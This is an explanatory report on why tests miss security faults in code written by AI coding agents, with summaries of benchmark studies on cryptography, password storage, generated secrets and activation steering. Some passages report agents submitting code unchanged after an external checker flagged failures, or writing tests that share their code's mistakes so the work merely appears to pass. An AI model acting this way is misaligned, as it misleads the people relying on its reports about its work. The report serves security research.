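Some security faults cannot be detected from any single run of a program. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) distinguished requirements that apply to each run on its own from requirements that apply to a set of runs in *Hyperproperties*. "The service never returns an altered note" is of the first kind, since one bad run refutes it. Many rules about leaking information are of the second kind, because finding the leak requires comparing runs.

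A note encrypted with a fixed nonce, for example, still decrypts correctly. A single encryption with a nonce of twelve zero bytes looks the same as one whose random nonce happened to be all zeros. The fault appears only when someone compares two encryptions, which a round-trip test never does.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent, a system that edits code and runs commands on its own, to write `verify_password()` for the web framework Django. When there is no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy password check so that the response takes about as long either way. The agent's version returned immediately. Its answers were correct, but an attacker could compare response times to learn which usernames exist.

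Even a test that includes an attack can miss the difference if it checks only the output. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two programs that receive a malicious file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but the execution record shows that one tried to open the forbidden file and failed, while the other rejected the path without trying to open the file.

### Five tests of the notes service

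The table applies five tests to the specified design and three substitutes, assuming that decryption returns raw bytes. Salted SHA-256 replaces only the login record, and the other two substitutes replace only the encryption, so not every test applies to every substitute.

| Test | Specified design | Salted SHA-256 | AES-CBC | Repeating-key XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saved note decrypts to the same text | Pass | n/a | Pass | Pass |
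| A wrong password fails | Pass | Pass | n/a | n/a |
| The stored value differs from the password | Pass | Pass | n/a | n/a |
| The service refuses an altered note | Pass | n/a | Depends on the byte altered | Fail |
| Output matches published values for the named scheme | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first three tests are the easiest to write, and every substitute passes all three. The last is a *known-answer test*, which compares the output with published values for fixed inputs. It works only if those values come from a source other than the code under test.

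#### Passing a tampering test by accident

The tampering test ought to separate AES-CBC from AES-GCM. A typical version flips a bit and expects an error:

```
ciphertext[-1] ^= 1
expect_error(decrypt, note_key, iv, ciphertext)
```

CBC usually passes. The change turns the last block of text into 16 unpredictable bytes. The chance that they happen to end in valid padding, which can be one to sixteen bytes long, is

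1/256 + 1/256² + … + 1/256¹⁶ ≈ 1/255

or about once in 256 tries. The rest of the time the program reports a padding error, and the test counts this as a refusal of the altered note.

The result depends on where the test makes its change. Take a 100-byte note in plain English, which fills seven blocks including its padding, and flip the lowest bit of one byte:

| Byte changed | Effect on the decrypted note | Does the program report an error? |
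|---|---|---|
| Last byte of the ciphertext | The last block becomes garbage | Yes, about 255 times in 256 |
| First byte of the ciphertext | The first block becomes garbage and one character of the second changes | Not from the padding |
| First byte of the initialization vector | One character changes | No |

In the second case, the program will often convert the decrypted bytes to text with the UTF-8 encoding, which doesn't allow every sequence of bytes. Sixteen random bytes form valid UTF-8 only about once in 10,000 tries, so the conversion would nearly always raise an error and the test would pass again. Even repeating-key XOR can pass this way if the test flips all eight bits of a byte instead of just one bit, because that turns an English letter into a byte that UTF-8 doesn't allow between two ordinary letters.

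The third case is the attack from the previous section that changed a door code from `0417` to `9417` by altering the initialization vector. It causes neither a padding error nor a conversion error. A tampering test could therefore pass even though the service accepts the kind of tampering most useful to an attacker. The padding errors that make the test pass can also help an attacker decrypt notes.

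If the test generates a new random initialization vector on each run, it will occasionally fail. A team that runs its tests 20 times a day would see a failure about once every 13 days. The failure correctly shows that the protection is missing, but the test will almost certainly pass when someone runs it again, so the team may dismiss the test as unreliable.

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

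An assistant often writes the tests as well as the code. If it has misunderstood the design, both can rest on the same wrong assumption, so the tests pass.

The `encrypt_note` function in the previous section accepted the note's identifier but never passed it to the cipher. An assistant that made this mistake would probably write a test that encrypts note 17 and decrypts it as note 17, which would pass. A test that decrypts the same ciphertext as note 42 and expects an error would fail, exposing the mistake. But anyone who thinks of that test already knows what the identifier is for, and is unlikely to have left it out.

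The mistake with Argon2id's memory units can go undetected in the same way. An assistant that passes 64, expecting 64 MiB, may then check that the stored record contains `m=64`, and the check succeeds because it relies on the same mistaken belief about units. A known-answer test won't catch the mistake either if the assistant copies the expected value from its own code's output.

A round-trip test catches some mistakes, such as encrypting with one key and decrypting with another. It misses mistakes that the two functions share, because the note still decrypts correctly as long as the decryption reverses the encryption. An *interoperability test*, in which the program and a separate implementation must each accept the other's output, doesn't have this weakness unless the other implementation makes the same mistake.

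### Moving a file signer from RSA to ML-DSA-44

*Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (Alquwayfili, 2026) measured how often code passes its own round trip but fails with other software. The study concerns *digital signatures*, which let anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a file. RSA is a long-established signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is meant to resist such attacks, and ML-DSA-44 is one of its parameter sets.

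#### The task

Each agent received a small command-line program in the Go language that creates keys, signs files and verifies signatures with RSA. It had to write a version that used ML-DSA-44 and followed a written contract. The contract fixed several details beyond the algorithm:

- The program signs the original bytes of the file, where the RSA version signed a SHA-256 hash of them.
- Signing and verification both use the context `filesigner/v1`, a label that ML-DSA combines with the message.
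- Key files use standard structures that other software can read without conversion.
- Signing uses fresh randomness, so the same file gets a different signature each time.
- An invalid signature and a malformed input produce different exit codes.

An external checker ran 40 checks on each finished program, exchanging files with the cryptographic library OpenSSL. Write A for the agent's program and B for OpenSSL, S for signing and V for verifying, c for the required context, and sk and pk for the private and public keys. The checker required both

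V_B(pk_A, m, S_A(sk_A, m, c), c) = 1

V_A(pk_B, m, S_B(sk_B, m, c), c) = 1

so each side had to accept the other's keys and signatures. A local round trip uses A in every position. The checker also tried altered messages, wrong keys, wrong or missing contexts and damaged signatures, all of which the program had to reject. As a control, Alquwayfili gave the evaluation 16 cases with known outcomes, including programs with deliberate faults, and it got all of them right.

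The experiment compared two conditions. In both, the agent had the contract, the documentation, a compiler and OpenSSL, and was told to test its program against the contract and fix every failure. In one, it could also call the checker and read which checks had failed. Four configurations of locally run models each made 20 attempts per condition, 160 in total.

#### Results of the 160 attempts

The context window in the table is the amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in thousands of tokens (pieces of words).

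| Model and context window | Passed the local round trip | Passed all 40 checks without checker access | Passed all 40 with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, 32K | 8 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 128K | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 32K | 5 of 40 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 128K | 3 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Of the 52 programs that passed the local round trip, 12 failed an external requirement. All 11 local passes from Qwen3-Coder and Nemotron failed externally, compared with one of 41 from Qwen3.8. A local pass was therefore good evidence that a Qwen3.8 program met the external requirements, but useless as evidence for the other two models, and the test result alone didn't show which case applied.

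The recorded examples of hidden failures involve key files. Two Qwen3-Coder programs wrote the library's raw key bytes into files labelled as standard private and public keys, without the structure that the standard formats require. Their loading code read the raw bytes back, so signing and verifying worked. OpenSSL rejected the files, and each program failed 18 of the 40 checks. Many of those failures occurred because OpenSSL couldn't run later checks with keys it couldn't read.

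Another Qwen3-Coder program signed with an empty context but verified with `filesigner/v1`. Because the contexts differed, even a local test failed, and the agent repaired the signing call after the checker reported the problem. If verification had also used an empty context, the local test would have passed.

#### Why the checker didn't help

Access to the checker didn't raise the number of complete successes in any of the four comparisons. Twenty attempts per condition are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. For Qwen3.8 at 128K, the 95% interval for the success rate is 69.9% to 97.2% in both conditions.

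The agents' use of the checker explains part of the result. Qwen3.8 at 128K called it in 18 attempts, and each time its program already passed everything on the first call. At 32K, Qwen3.8 never called the checker. Nemotron called it in only two attempts.

Qwen3-Coder used the checker in 16 of its 20 attempts but often failed to fix the problems the checker reported. In one attempt, the checker reported that OpenSSL couldn't load the keys. The agent read some documentation, reran its own local tests, which passed, and submitted the program unchanged. The checker was optional in this study, so requiring its checks to pass before submission might work better.

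Context length mattered much more. Cutting Qwen3.8's window from 128K to 32K reduced complete successes from 36 of 40 to 4 of 40, mostly because attempts filled the window or ended in replies that the surrounding software couldn't use.

#### Newer models and what a failure means

Alquwayfili also ran four exploratory trials with stronger commercial models, giving GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 one attempt each with the checker and one without. All four programs passed all 40 checks. Astra's first call to the checker returned 19 failures, which Astra then fixed, while Fable's program passed on the first call. One trial per condition can't establish a success rate, but the trials show that at least some current agents can complete the task without the checker.

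A contract failure in this study need not be exploitable. A key file that OpenSSL can't read is inconvenient but doesn't make signatures easier to forge. ML-DSA permits an empty context, so ignoring the required one breaks this application's rules but not the algorithm's. The twelve programs are evidence that local tests miss departures from a specification, but they provide little evidence of how often those departures weaken security. Passing all 40 checks wouldn't prove a program secure either, because the checker doesn't cover timing attacks, for example.

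### Wider evidence from security benchmarks

Other studies have directly measured how much insecure code passes functional tests, across many kinds of vulnerability. Most of their tasks don't involve cryptography, and their requests generally don't name a cryptographic scheme, so they can't show how often assistants replace a requested scheme with a weaker one.

SusVibes, a benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each began with a change that fixed a vulnerability. The researchers removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the risk. They kept a task only if the original vulnerable code, written by people, passed the functional tests (about 67 per task on average) and failed the security tests.

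Claude 4 Sonnet had the best functionality result, passing the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

Newer models do better than that one. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), a post the security vendor Endor Labs updated on September 4, reports that 87.2% of Claude Fable 5.1's solutions were functional and 37.4% were secure. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), published four days later, reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On these figures, nearly three in five working solutions from each model failed a security test.

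The new scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Endor Labs uses 200 tasks, according to its *AI code security benchmark*. It leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict, and doesn't count solutions it judges to be memorised or looked up. Counting memorised solutions would raise Fable's scores to 93.9% and 41.3%. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* explains that the company has had to correct its scoring before.

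DualGauge, the benchmark by Patir and colleagues, gives models a description of a program but no existing code. Each of its 307 tasks has both functional and security tests. In Python, GPT-5 passed all the functional tests on 38.6% of tasks, and all the functional and security tests on 14.8%. The coding agent Codex, running the later GPT-5.4, reached 46.7% and 24.3%. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human reviewers.

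The agents' reported failures resemble the shared mistakes above. The agents wrote their own tests and submitted the code once those passed. In a small audit, nine of ten failures to control untrusted input included a defence that didn't cover the actual attack. If an agent tests its defence only against the attack it had in mind, the test will pass.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared what GPT 5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B did before submitting, on SusVibes tasks where both produced working code. The smaller model, whose code was less secure, was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk. But across tasks, the difference in security between the two models correlated only weakly with the difference in testing (0.19), compared with 0.50 for planning and 0.65 for writing protective code. These are correlations from one pair of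 models, but they suggest that telling an agent to write security tests may not achieve much by itself.

A second agent reviewing the code may not catch the fault either. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 Python security tasks and examined 1,030 results. They confirmed 170 *silent failures*, meaning code that parsed and passed the available functional checks but was insecure. The agent left out a needed protection in 82 of these, introduced a new vulnerability in 52, and added an inadequate defence in 36. Ten cases involved passwords, keys or similar secrets written directly into the code.

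In one case, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input. The agent added a length check, renamed some variables and kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Of the 170 failures, 115 came from systems that divide the work among several agents. In the three most common patterns, which account for 87 of those 115, a reviewing agent had examined the work and let the fault through. These counts don't give a success rate for reviewers, because they leave out faults that a reviewer caught and had repaired. The 170 cases also can't be used to estimate how often current agents fail, because all seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures.

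## What assistants choose when the request names no scheme

Suppose developers ask an assistant for Argon2id, and three programs in ten store passwords with salted SHA-256 instead. To interpret that result, we need to know what the assistant writes when the request names no function. If nine programs in ten use SHA-256 when the request says only "store the password", naming Argon2id prevented most of the weak code. Naming it made no difference if three in ten use SHA-256 in both cases.

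Weak code written for such an open request is an insecure default, and several recent studies measure these defaults.

### Twelve security functions in Java

For *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) collected 23,760 Java programs from two models, GPT-5.5 and the older open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They reused 12 security functions from the earlier ChatGPT study by Mousavi and colleagues. Nine use Java's built-in cryptography for jobs such as encrypting data or deriving a key from a password, and three concern secure network connections. Each function has three differently worded tasks, and each model answered every task 30 times under each of 11 conditions.

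In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the task and instructions for formatting the program. The tasks left most cryptographic choices open, although one of the twelve functions was encryption in CBC mode. A program counted as valid if it used the Java interface the task called for and compiled, after small repairs such as adding a missing import. The researchers then checked the valid programs for 13 kinds of misuse, using a code scanner called CryptoGuard and manual review.

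| Baseline result | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs, out of 1,080 | 1,019 (94.4%) | 973 (90.1%) |
| Valid programs with detected misuse | 373 (36.6%) | 569 (58.5%) |
| Valid programs without detected misuse, as a share of all 1,080 | 59.8% | 37.4% |

"Misuse" covers more here than in the earlier classification. Five of the 13 categories concern the choice of an algorithm or setting: ECB mode, short keys, too few iterations, broken hash functions and weak message authentication codes. Another five concern secrets and random values that an attacker could predict, such as a hard-coded key. The last three concern network connections. A program that uses AES-GCM with a hard-coded key therefore counts the same as one that uses ECB, so the 36.6% figure for GPT-5.5 doesn't measure how often its programs chose a weak algorithm.

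#### Which functions fail

The failures cluster in a few functions. Every valid Llama program for symmetric encryption, message authentication, key derivation, secure sockets, hostname verification and certificate validation contained misuse, while none of its programs for asymmetric encryption or digital signatures did. GPT-5.5 also showed no misuse in those two functions or in random number generation, but it often failed on key derivation, key storage and secure sockets.

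Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to requirements that the task leaves unstated. If someone asks for a key derived from a password, the program also needs a salt, an iteration count and a safe way to obtain the password, and a plausible program can get any of these wrong. The clean results also depend on which misuses the researchers looked for. Their list has no category for unsafe padding in RSA encryption, for example, so "no detected misuse" in asymmetric encryption is weaker evidence than it seems.

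If the task is to derive a key from a password and the program calls a plain hash instead, it counts as invalid because it has not used the required interface, so the misuse rate excludes it. The rate in the earlier ChatGPT study excludes four such programs for the same reason. Neither rate therefore measures how often a model uses a plain hash for key derivation, a failure that matters for the notes service.

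#### Earlier models

Mousavi and colleagues tested GPT-4 in September 2023 and found misuse in about 70% of the programs they assessed, across 16 functions. The newer study reused 12 of those functions, for which the published rates of 62% for cryptography and 85% for secure connections give an overall misuse rate of roughly two thirds. GPT-4 produced no secure programs for symmetric encryption or key storage. It misused asymmetric encryption in about 24% of programs, while GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse there.

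Mousavi and colleagues compared GPT-4's 62% with an earlier survey of open-source Java projects, in which about 64% of cryptographic calls contained misuse. The similarity is consistent with the idea that models reproduce the code they learned from, but it is weak evidence because the survey examined whole projects and GPT-4 wrote short programs.

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has a longer series of results. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that models avoided insecure cryptographic algorithms in 86% of the relevant tasks, a rate that had barely changed since the company's first report in 2025. Veracode has tested more than 150 models by asking each to complete functions in four languages, and it checks the results with its own scanner.

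Veracode's result looks much better than the Java results mainly because its category concerns the algorithm, while the Java study also counts predictable keys, constant salts and unverified connections. SHA-256 isn't a broken algorithm, so a program that stores passwords with it might well pass a check like Veracode's.

### General instructions and retrieved guidance

The other ten conditions in the Java study added something to the request. One added an instruction to write secure, modern code and "avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes", but it named no particular algorithm, so the request still left the choice to the assistant.

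The rest used *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the closest passages to the prompt. The collection held 2,954 passages, nearly all from Java's documentation and official security guides. It also included 20 working code examples and 13 short descriptions of known misuse patterns. In eight conditions, the search supplied five passages per task. In the other, a researcher chose the passages.

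The table gives the share of valid programs with detected misuse.

| Added to the request | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| General security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages found by keyword search | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages found by three searches that compare meaning | 5.6% to 14.2% | 25.8% to 29.5% |
| Passages chosen by a researcher | 9.1% | 21.5% |
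| Interface documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides only | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Misuse patterns only | 0% | 29.5% |

The general instruction reduced GPT-5.5's misuse by 18.9 percentage points, about half, but Llama's by only 5.2. The improvement shows that GPT-5.5 was capable of writing better versions of some of its weak programs. More than one in six of its valid programs still contained misuse, and the instruction's wording may be partly responsible, since it covers algorithms and modes but not hard-coded keys.

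Retrieved passages helped more, especially when the search compared meaning instead of matching words. In the researchers' judgment, the keyword search found a relevant passage for only half the tasks, compared with 86% to 92% for the other searches. Code examples did well for both models, although the 20 examples make up less than 1% of the collection. The interface documentation, which mostly explains how to call each function, helped least. The ranking of sources is uncertain because results vary so much between tasks that most of the differences could come from the benchmark's selection of tasks.

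#### The zero result

GPT-5.5's best result came from the misuse patterns. Among its 1,016 valid programs in that condition, the researchers detected no misuse at all.

This result is partly circular because the researchers wrote the patterns from the same list of 13 categories that they used to judge the programs. Each pattern describes a mistake, explains its consequences and gives a rule for avoiding it, so GPT-5.5 received some of the grading criteria with the task. Zero detected misuse means that the programs avoided the listed mistakes. It is not evidence about mistakes missing from the list, such as encryption without an authentication tag. Lu and colleagues make the same point about unseen vulnerabilities.

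The result is not entirely circular, because the model still had to apply the rules. Llama received the same patterns, yet 29.5% of its valid programs contained misuse. Listing the mistakes to avoid in the prompt may work very well with a strong model, but only if the team can name them. For the notes service, the list would have to include fast password hashes and unauthenticated encryption, which the 13 categories don't clearly cover.

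Some of the circularity also affects the searches of the whole collection. The search with the lowest misuse rate for both models drew about 14% of its passages from the misuse patterns, far more than their share of the collection.

#### First drafts without reasoning

All these figures describe first drafts, since each model returned one program from one prompt without compiling it, running it or seeing an error. GPT-5.5's reasoning effort was also set to "none", so it answered without reasoning first. A coding agent that reasons and revises might do better, but how much better is unclear because functional tests rarely expose weak cryptography. One researcher did the manual review, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

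### How assistants store passwords

The Java study has no task for login records, the most exposed part of the notes service, but other studies give some idea of what assistants choose for them.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python tasks to each of seven tools. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the tools are from the 2024 generation and include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. They found no program that used MD5 or a similarly insecure hash function. But many tools used SHA-256 for passwords, and many programs that hashed passwords left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one. Most of the 210 credential-handling weaknesses involved passwords in plain text.

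These tools had therefore moved away from MD5 without adopting a work factor, so an attacker could still test guesses quickly.

The wording of the request may encourage the fast hash. One of the study's prompts describes a program that hashes the password and generates a random salt, and salted SHA-256 satisfies that description. Some other prompts named bcrypt, and the paper doesn't report their results separately, so its findings are mostly, but not entirely, about what assistants choose by default.

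MD5 is more common in older conversations with real users. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code that ChatGPT wrote for users between April 2023 and May 2024. Of 264 conversations with code that referred to hash functions, 54 (about a fifth) triggered at least one rule for weak cryptography, usually because of MD5 or SHA-1. That share doesn't measure how many passwords were badly stored, because MD5 can also serve as a simple checksum for detecting accidental damage to a file. The rule for MD5 used on a password matched only two Python snippets. The rules also check only the code, so the results don't show whether a user had asked for MD5.

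#### Claude Code and Codex

Newer agents did considerably better in a small test from April 2026. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, a report from the research group Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, build the same web application. Each agent built it three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, which uses JavaScript or TypeScript, for 12 sessions in total.

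The first of six prompts asked for registration and login with an email address and password. It didn't mention hashing at all, yet every session produced a slow password hash:

| Agent | Python sessions | Next.js sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bcrypt in 3 of 3 | bcrypt in 3 of 3 |
| Codex | PBKDF2 with SHA-256 in 3 of 3 | scrypt in 3 of 3 |

Neither agent used Argon2id in any session. None of the defaults was a fast hash, but a developer whose design depended on Argon2id would still have received a different function every time if the request didn't name it.

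The two Python defaults differ in strength. Claude Code used the bcrypt library's default cost factor of 12. Codex used a random 16-byte salt and 210,000 iterations. Ong and Vikati reproduce a comment from Codex's code that describes this number as recommended by OWASP. According to a reference page from the Swiss university EPFL, OWASP's 2023 recommendation was 210,000 iterations for PBKDF2 with SHA-512, but 600,000 with SHA-256.

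Codex apparently used one hash function with the iteration count meant for the other. At 210,000 iterations, the graphics card would need about 65 minutes per account to try the candidate list used earlier, compared with 25 hours for bcrypt at cost 12. Ong and Vikati consider Codex's setting acceptable because it meets NIST's older recommendation, but that document's minimum is only 1,000 iterations. The comment citing OWASP makes the weakness harder to notice because it gives reviewers less reason to look up the number.

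Good hashing also can't protect a trivial password. In 9 of the 12 sessions, the finished application let a user register with the password `a`.

#### Does avoiding a dependency explain the difference?

Ong and Vikati describe the split as a difference in habits. Claude Code installed well-known security packages, while Codex more often used what came with the language. Python's standard library includes PBKDF2, and Node.js, which runs the Next.js application, includes scrypt. Python's bcrypt is a separate package, so an agent that avoids adding a *dependency* (outside code that the program needs) has to choose another scheme.

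There are good reasons to avoid adding a password package. On March 31, 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with roughly 83 million weekly downloads, and published two versions containing malware. An application that adds no password package can't be compromised that way through one.

Codex's other choices only partly fit the explanation that it avoids adding packages. The application had to issue JSON Web Tokens, which are signed statements that keep a user logged in. In at least two of its six sessions, Codex wrote the token code from scratch using HMAC, while Claude Code used a library every time. But in at least one Python session, Codex used a third-party token library and still stored passwords with PBKDF2, so a general refusal to add packages can't explain its use of PBKDF2 there.

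Avoiding dependencies also doesn't explain why Codex preferred PBKDF2 to scrypt in Python, because Python's standard library normally includes scrypt too. Scrypt would have made each password guess require more memory. Codex may simply have reproduced whichever function appears most often in code for each language. The agents' hidden instructions could also have influenced the choice. Ong and Vikati tested complete products, so they couldn't separate the models' effects from those of the surrounding software.

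The test did not vary the project's dependencies. Repeating the same prompts with bcrypt and Argon2 already installed could settle much of the question. If Codex then used one of them, the need to add a package would be a likely cause of its earlier choice. If it still wrote PBKDF2, a general default to that scheme would be more likely. With only three sessions per agent and framework, the existing results show a consistent difference but not its cause.

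Using the standard library can also leave the developer with more security code to check. One of Codex's Python token checks compared signatures with the ordinary `==` operator, which can take slightly longer when more of the signature matches. An attacker might in theory learn the correct signature from these timing differences, though this is difficult over a network. Ong and Vikati also criticise the code for not checking the token's algorithm field. That would be dangerous if the program used the field to choose how to verify a token, but a program that always computes HMAC would still reject an unsigned token.

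### Passwords written by the model

Applications also need their own secrets, such as a database password or the notes service's master key. A program should get these from a cryptographic random number generator, but a language model can instead write a string that looks random.

*Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the AI security company Irregular, shows how weak passwords written by a language model can be. Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, each in a new conversation and without tools. The model returned only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

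That password has 16 characters and mixes letters, digits and symbols, so ordinary strength meters rate it highly. If a generator had chosen each character at random, with equal probability, from the 70 that Irregular counted, the password would have about 98 bits of *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability in which each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. Irregular estimated about 27 bits from the characters that appeared at each position. An attacker with one graphics card could try all of those roughly 134 million possibilities in about 22 hours, even against the notes service's Argon2id settings.

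Even the estimate of 27 bits is probably too high for these passwords. It adds up the unpredictability of each position as if the characters were independent, but the model tends to repeat whole sequences. An attacker who knew the model and the prompt could try the most common password first and succeed about one time in three, and a high work factor would not prevent this because it only slows down each guess.

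Coding agents can easily avoid the problem by running a command such as `openssl rand`. Whether they do depends on small differences in wording. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure generator when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote one itself when asked to "suggest" one. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, did the same. Some agents often generated passwords securely when asked to set up a "secure" MariaDB server, but could write one themselves when the request left out that word.

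Irregular doesn't report how often each agent made this mistake, but its study shows that the mistake can happen when nobody has asked for a password. In one example, an agent set up a database and put a password it had chosen into the configuration file. In another, an agent wrote a web service that read its access key from the server's settings but used a key written into the code if the setting was missing.

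With the same fallback for the notes service's master key, anyone who could read the source code could decrypt every note.

The conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied suggest that weak random number generators are a rarer problem. Among 3,032 conversations with code that generated random numbers, a manual review found only 17 cases where the code used an unsuitable generator for a security task. However, a search for generator calls can't find a secret that the model wrote directly into the code, because that code never calls a generator.

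### What CrypSteer shows about weak choices

The studies described so far compare the code that models produce. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026), from the same university group as the Java study, examines how five smaller models internally represent secure and insecure cryptographic code. Its method, CrypSteer, uses those findings to change the code the models write.

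A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every piece of text has an *activation*, a long list of numbers that the later layers use. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that separated secure code from insecure code:

1. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The two programs in a pair did the same job and differed in one cryptographic decision, such as a random key or a fixed one.
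2. They ran each program through the model and averaged its activations at one chosen layer.
3. They subtracted the insecure program's average from the secure program's. The result, a *repair vector*, records how the activations change when someone fixes the mistake.
4. They scaled the repair vectors to equal length, because the average for some groups was 14 to 22 times as long as for others and would have dominated the result.
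5. They searched for one direction that the vectors for as many of the ten kinds of mistake as possible had in common.

Repair vectors were much more similar for the same mistake in different programming languages than for different mistakes in one language. The vectors still shared a direction. When the researchers computed it from 70% of the original programs, between 89% and 98% of the repairs to the other 30% pointed at least partly along it.

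To influence new code, CrypSteer adds this direction to the model's activations as it writes:

h′ = h + ασv

Here h is the original activation, v is the shared direction with length one, σ is the typical spread of the model's activations for the collected programs, and α sets the strength. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. The table gives results for α = 1, with 6,000 programs per model in each column of rates. To count in the last column, code must also pass structural checks, such as compiling or parsing and making the calls the task needed.

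| Model | Secure without steering | Secure with CrypSteer | Gain in points | Gain in secure and valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.08% | 77.08% | 15.00 | 9.67 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.27% | 56.68% | 10.42 | 5.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.17% | 66.97% | 10.80 | 5.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.23% | 69.52% | 5.28 | 2.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.87% | 68.72% | 6.85 | 5.03 |

Subtracting the direction made the code less secure, and Llama's rate fell to 33.22%. Doubling the strength damaged the code enough to reduce the share of secure and valid programs in four of the five models.

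The researchers also recomputed the direction without any examples of the mistake they were about to test, and security still improved by 3.87 to 13.20 points. Examples of other repairs, such as replacing a fixed key, can therefore make a model less likely to use a weak hash.

These experiments are good evidence that the direction affects the models' choices, since moving along it and against it has opposite effects. The models' activations already differ between many secure and insecure programs, and a small change can make the secure version more likely. This suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the weak code.

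The experiments don't explain why the models so often write the insecure version. Possible causes include frequent examples of weak code in the training data, a library's defaults, and requests that leave too much unstated. CrypSteer would be compatible with any of these. A direction that separates two kinds of code also doesn't show that a model understands the attack or intends to write weak code. The direction might partly represent something that often accompanies security, such as a more modern programming style.

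The study's standard of security is also lower than the notes service's. In its pairs, CBC is the secure alternative to ECB, SHA-256 to SHA-1, and 100,000 iterations to 100. Under the notes service's design, CBC without authentication and SHA-256 for passwords would both be weaker substitutions. No pair compares a fast hash with Argon2id or unauthenticated encryption with GCM, so the results can't show whether the direction would favour Argon2id or GCM, the design's choices.

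All five models are small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which developers using a commercial assistant don't normally have, though they can still change the request.

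## What happens when the request names the scheme

The simplest change a developer can make to a request is to name the scheme, for example by writing "use AES-256-GCM" instead of "encrypt the notes". No published study appears to have measured how often an assistant then uses something weaker without saying so. Two experiments come close to measuring this, and a few accounts describe individual projects. These sources contain many examples of faults in the code around a requested scheme but very few clear cases of an assistant replacing the scheme.

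### CIPHER's secure prompts

CIPHER, the benchmark by Manolov and colleagues, measures how much the security guidance in a request matters. It has 150 Python tasks, each with three prompts for the same function. The insecure prompt encourages a mistake, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral prompt specifies production-ready code without security guidance, and the secure prompt lists good practices as requirements. Seven models answered each of the 450 prompts five times, producing 15,750 programs. GPT-4o then checked each program for 58 types of vulnerability.

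The table gives the share of programs in which the judge found at least one.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | Change from neutral to secure, in points | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 64.0% | −4.8 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | 73.7% | +0.1 | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 88.2% | −2.0 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 78.5% | −7.2 | 77.9% |
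| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3% | 72.8% | +1.5 | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | 51.3% | −2.4 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1% | 73.3% | −2.8 | 81.7% |
| All seven | 74.2% | 71.7% | −2.5 | 76.9% |

Listing the requirements lowered the pooled rate by only 2.5 percentage points compared with giving no guidance. Manolov and colleagues suggest that models satisfy the constraint stated in the prompt without securing the rest of the program. For example, a model told to avoid a fixed initialization vector might generate a random one and still leave out authentication. They call this a tentative hypothesis in their analysis but write in their conclusion that the results demonstrate it.

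If the hypothesis is right, a developer who names a scheme should usually get it, because the name is a stated constraint. A developer who asks for AES-256-GCM might receive it with a key written into the code, but probably wouldn't receive AES-CBC instead.

#### Why the headline rate can't test this

The secure prompts mostly require properties such as authenticated encryption, unique nonces or certificate checks, and they forbid old algorithms like MD5. AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 would both satisfy a requirement for authenticated encryption. Some prompts do name an algorithm to use, but the published rates combine their results with the rest.

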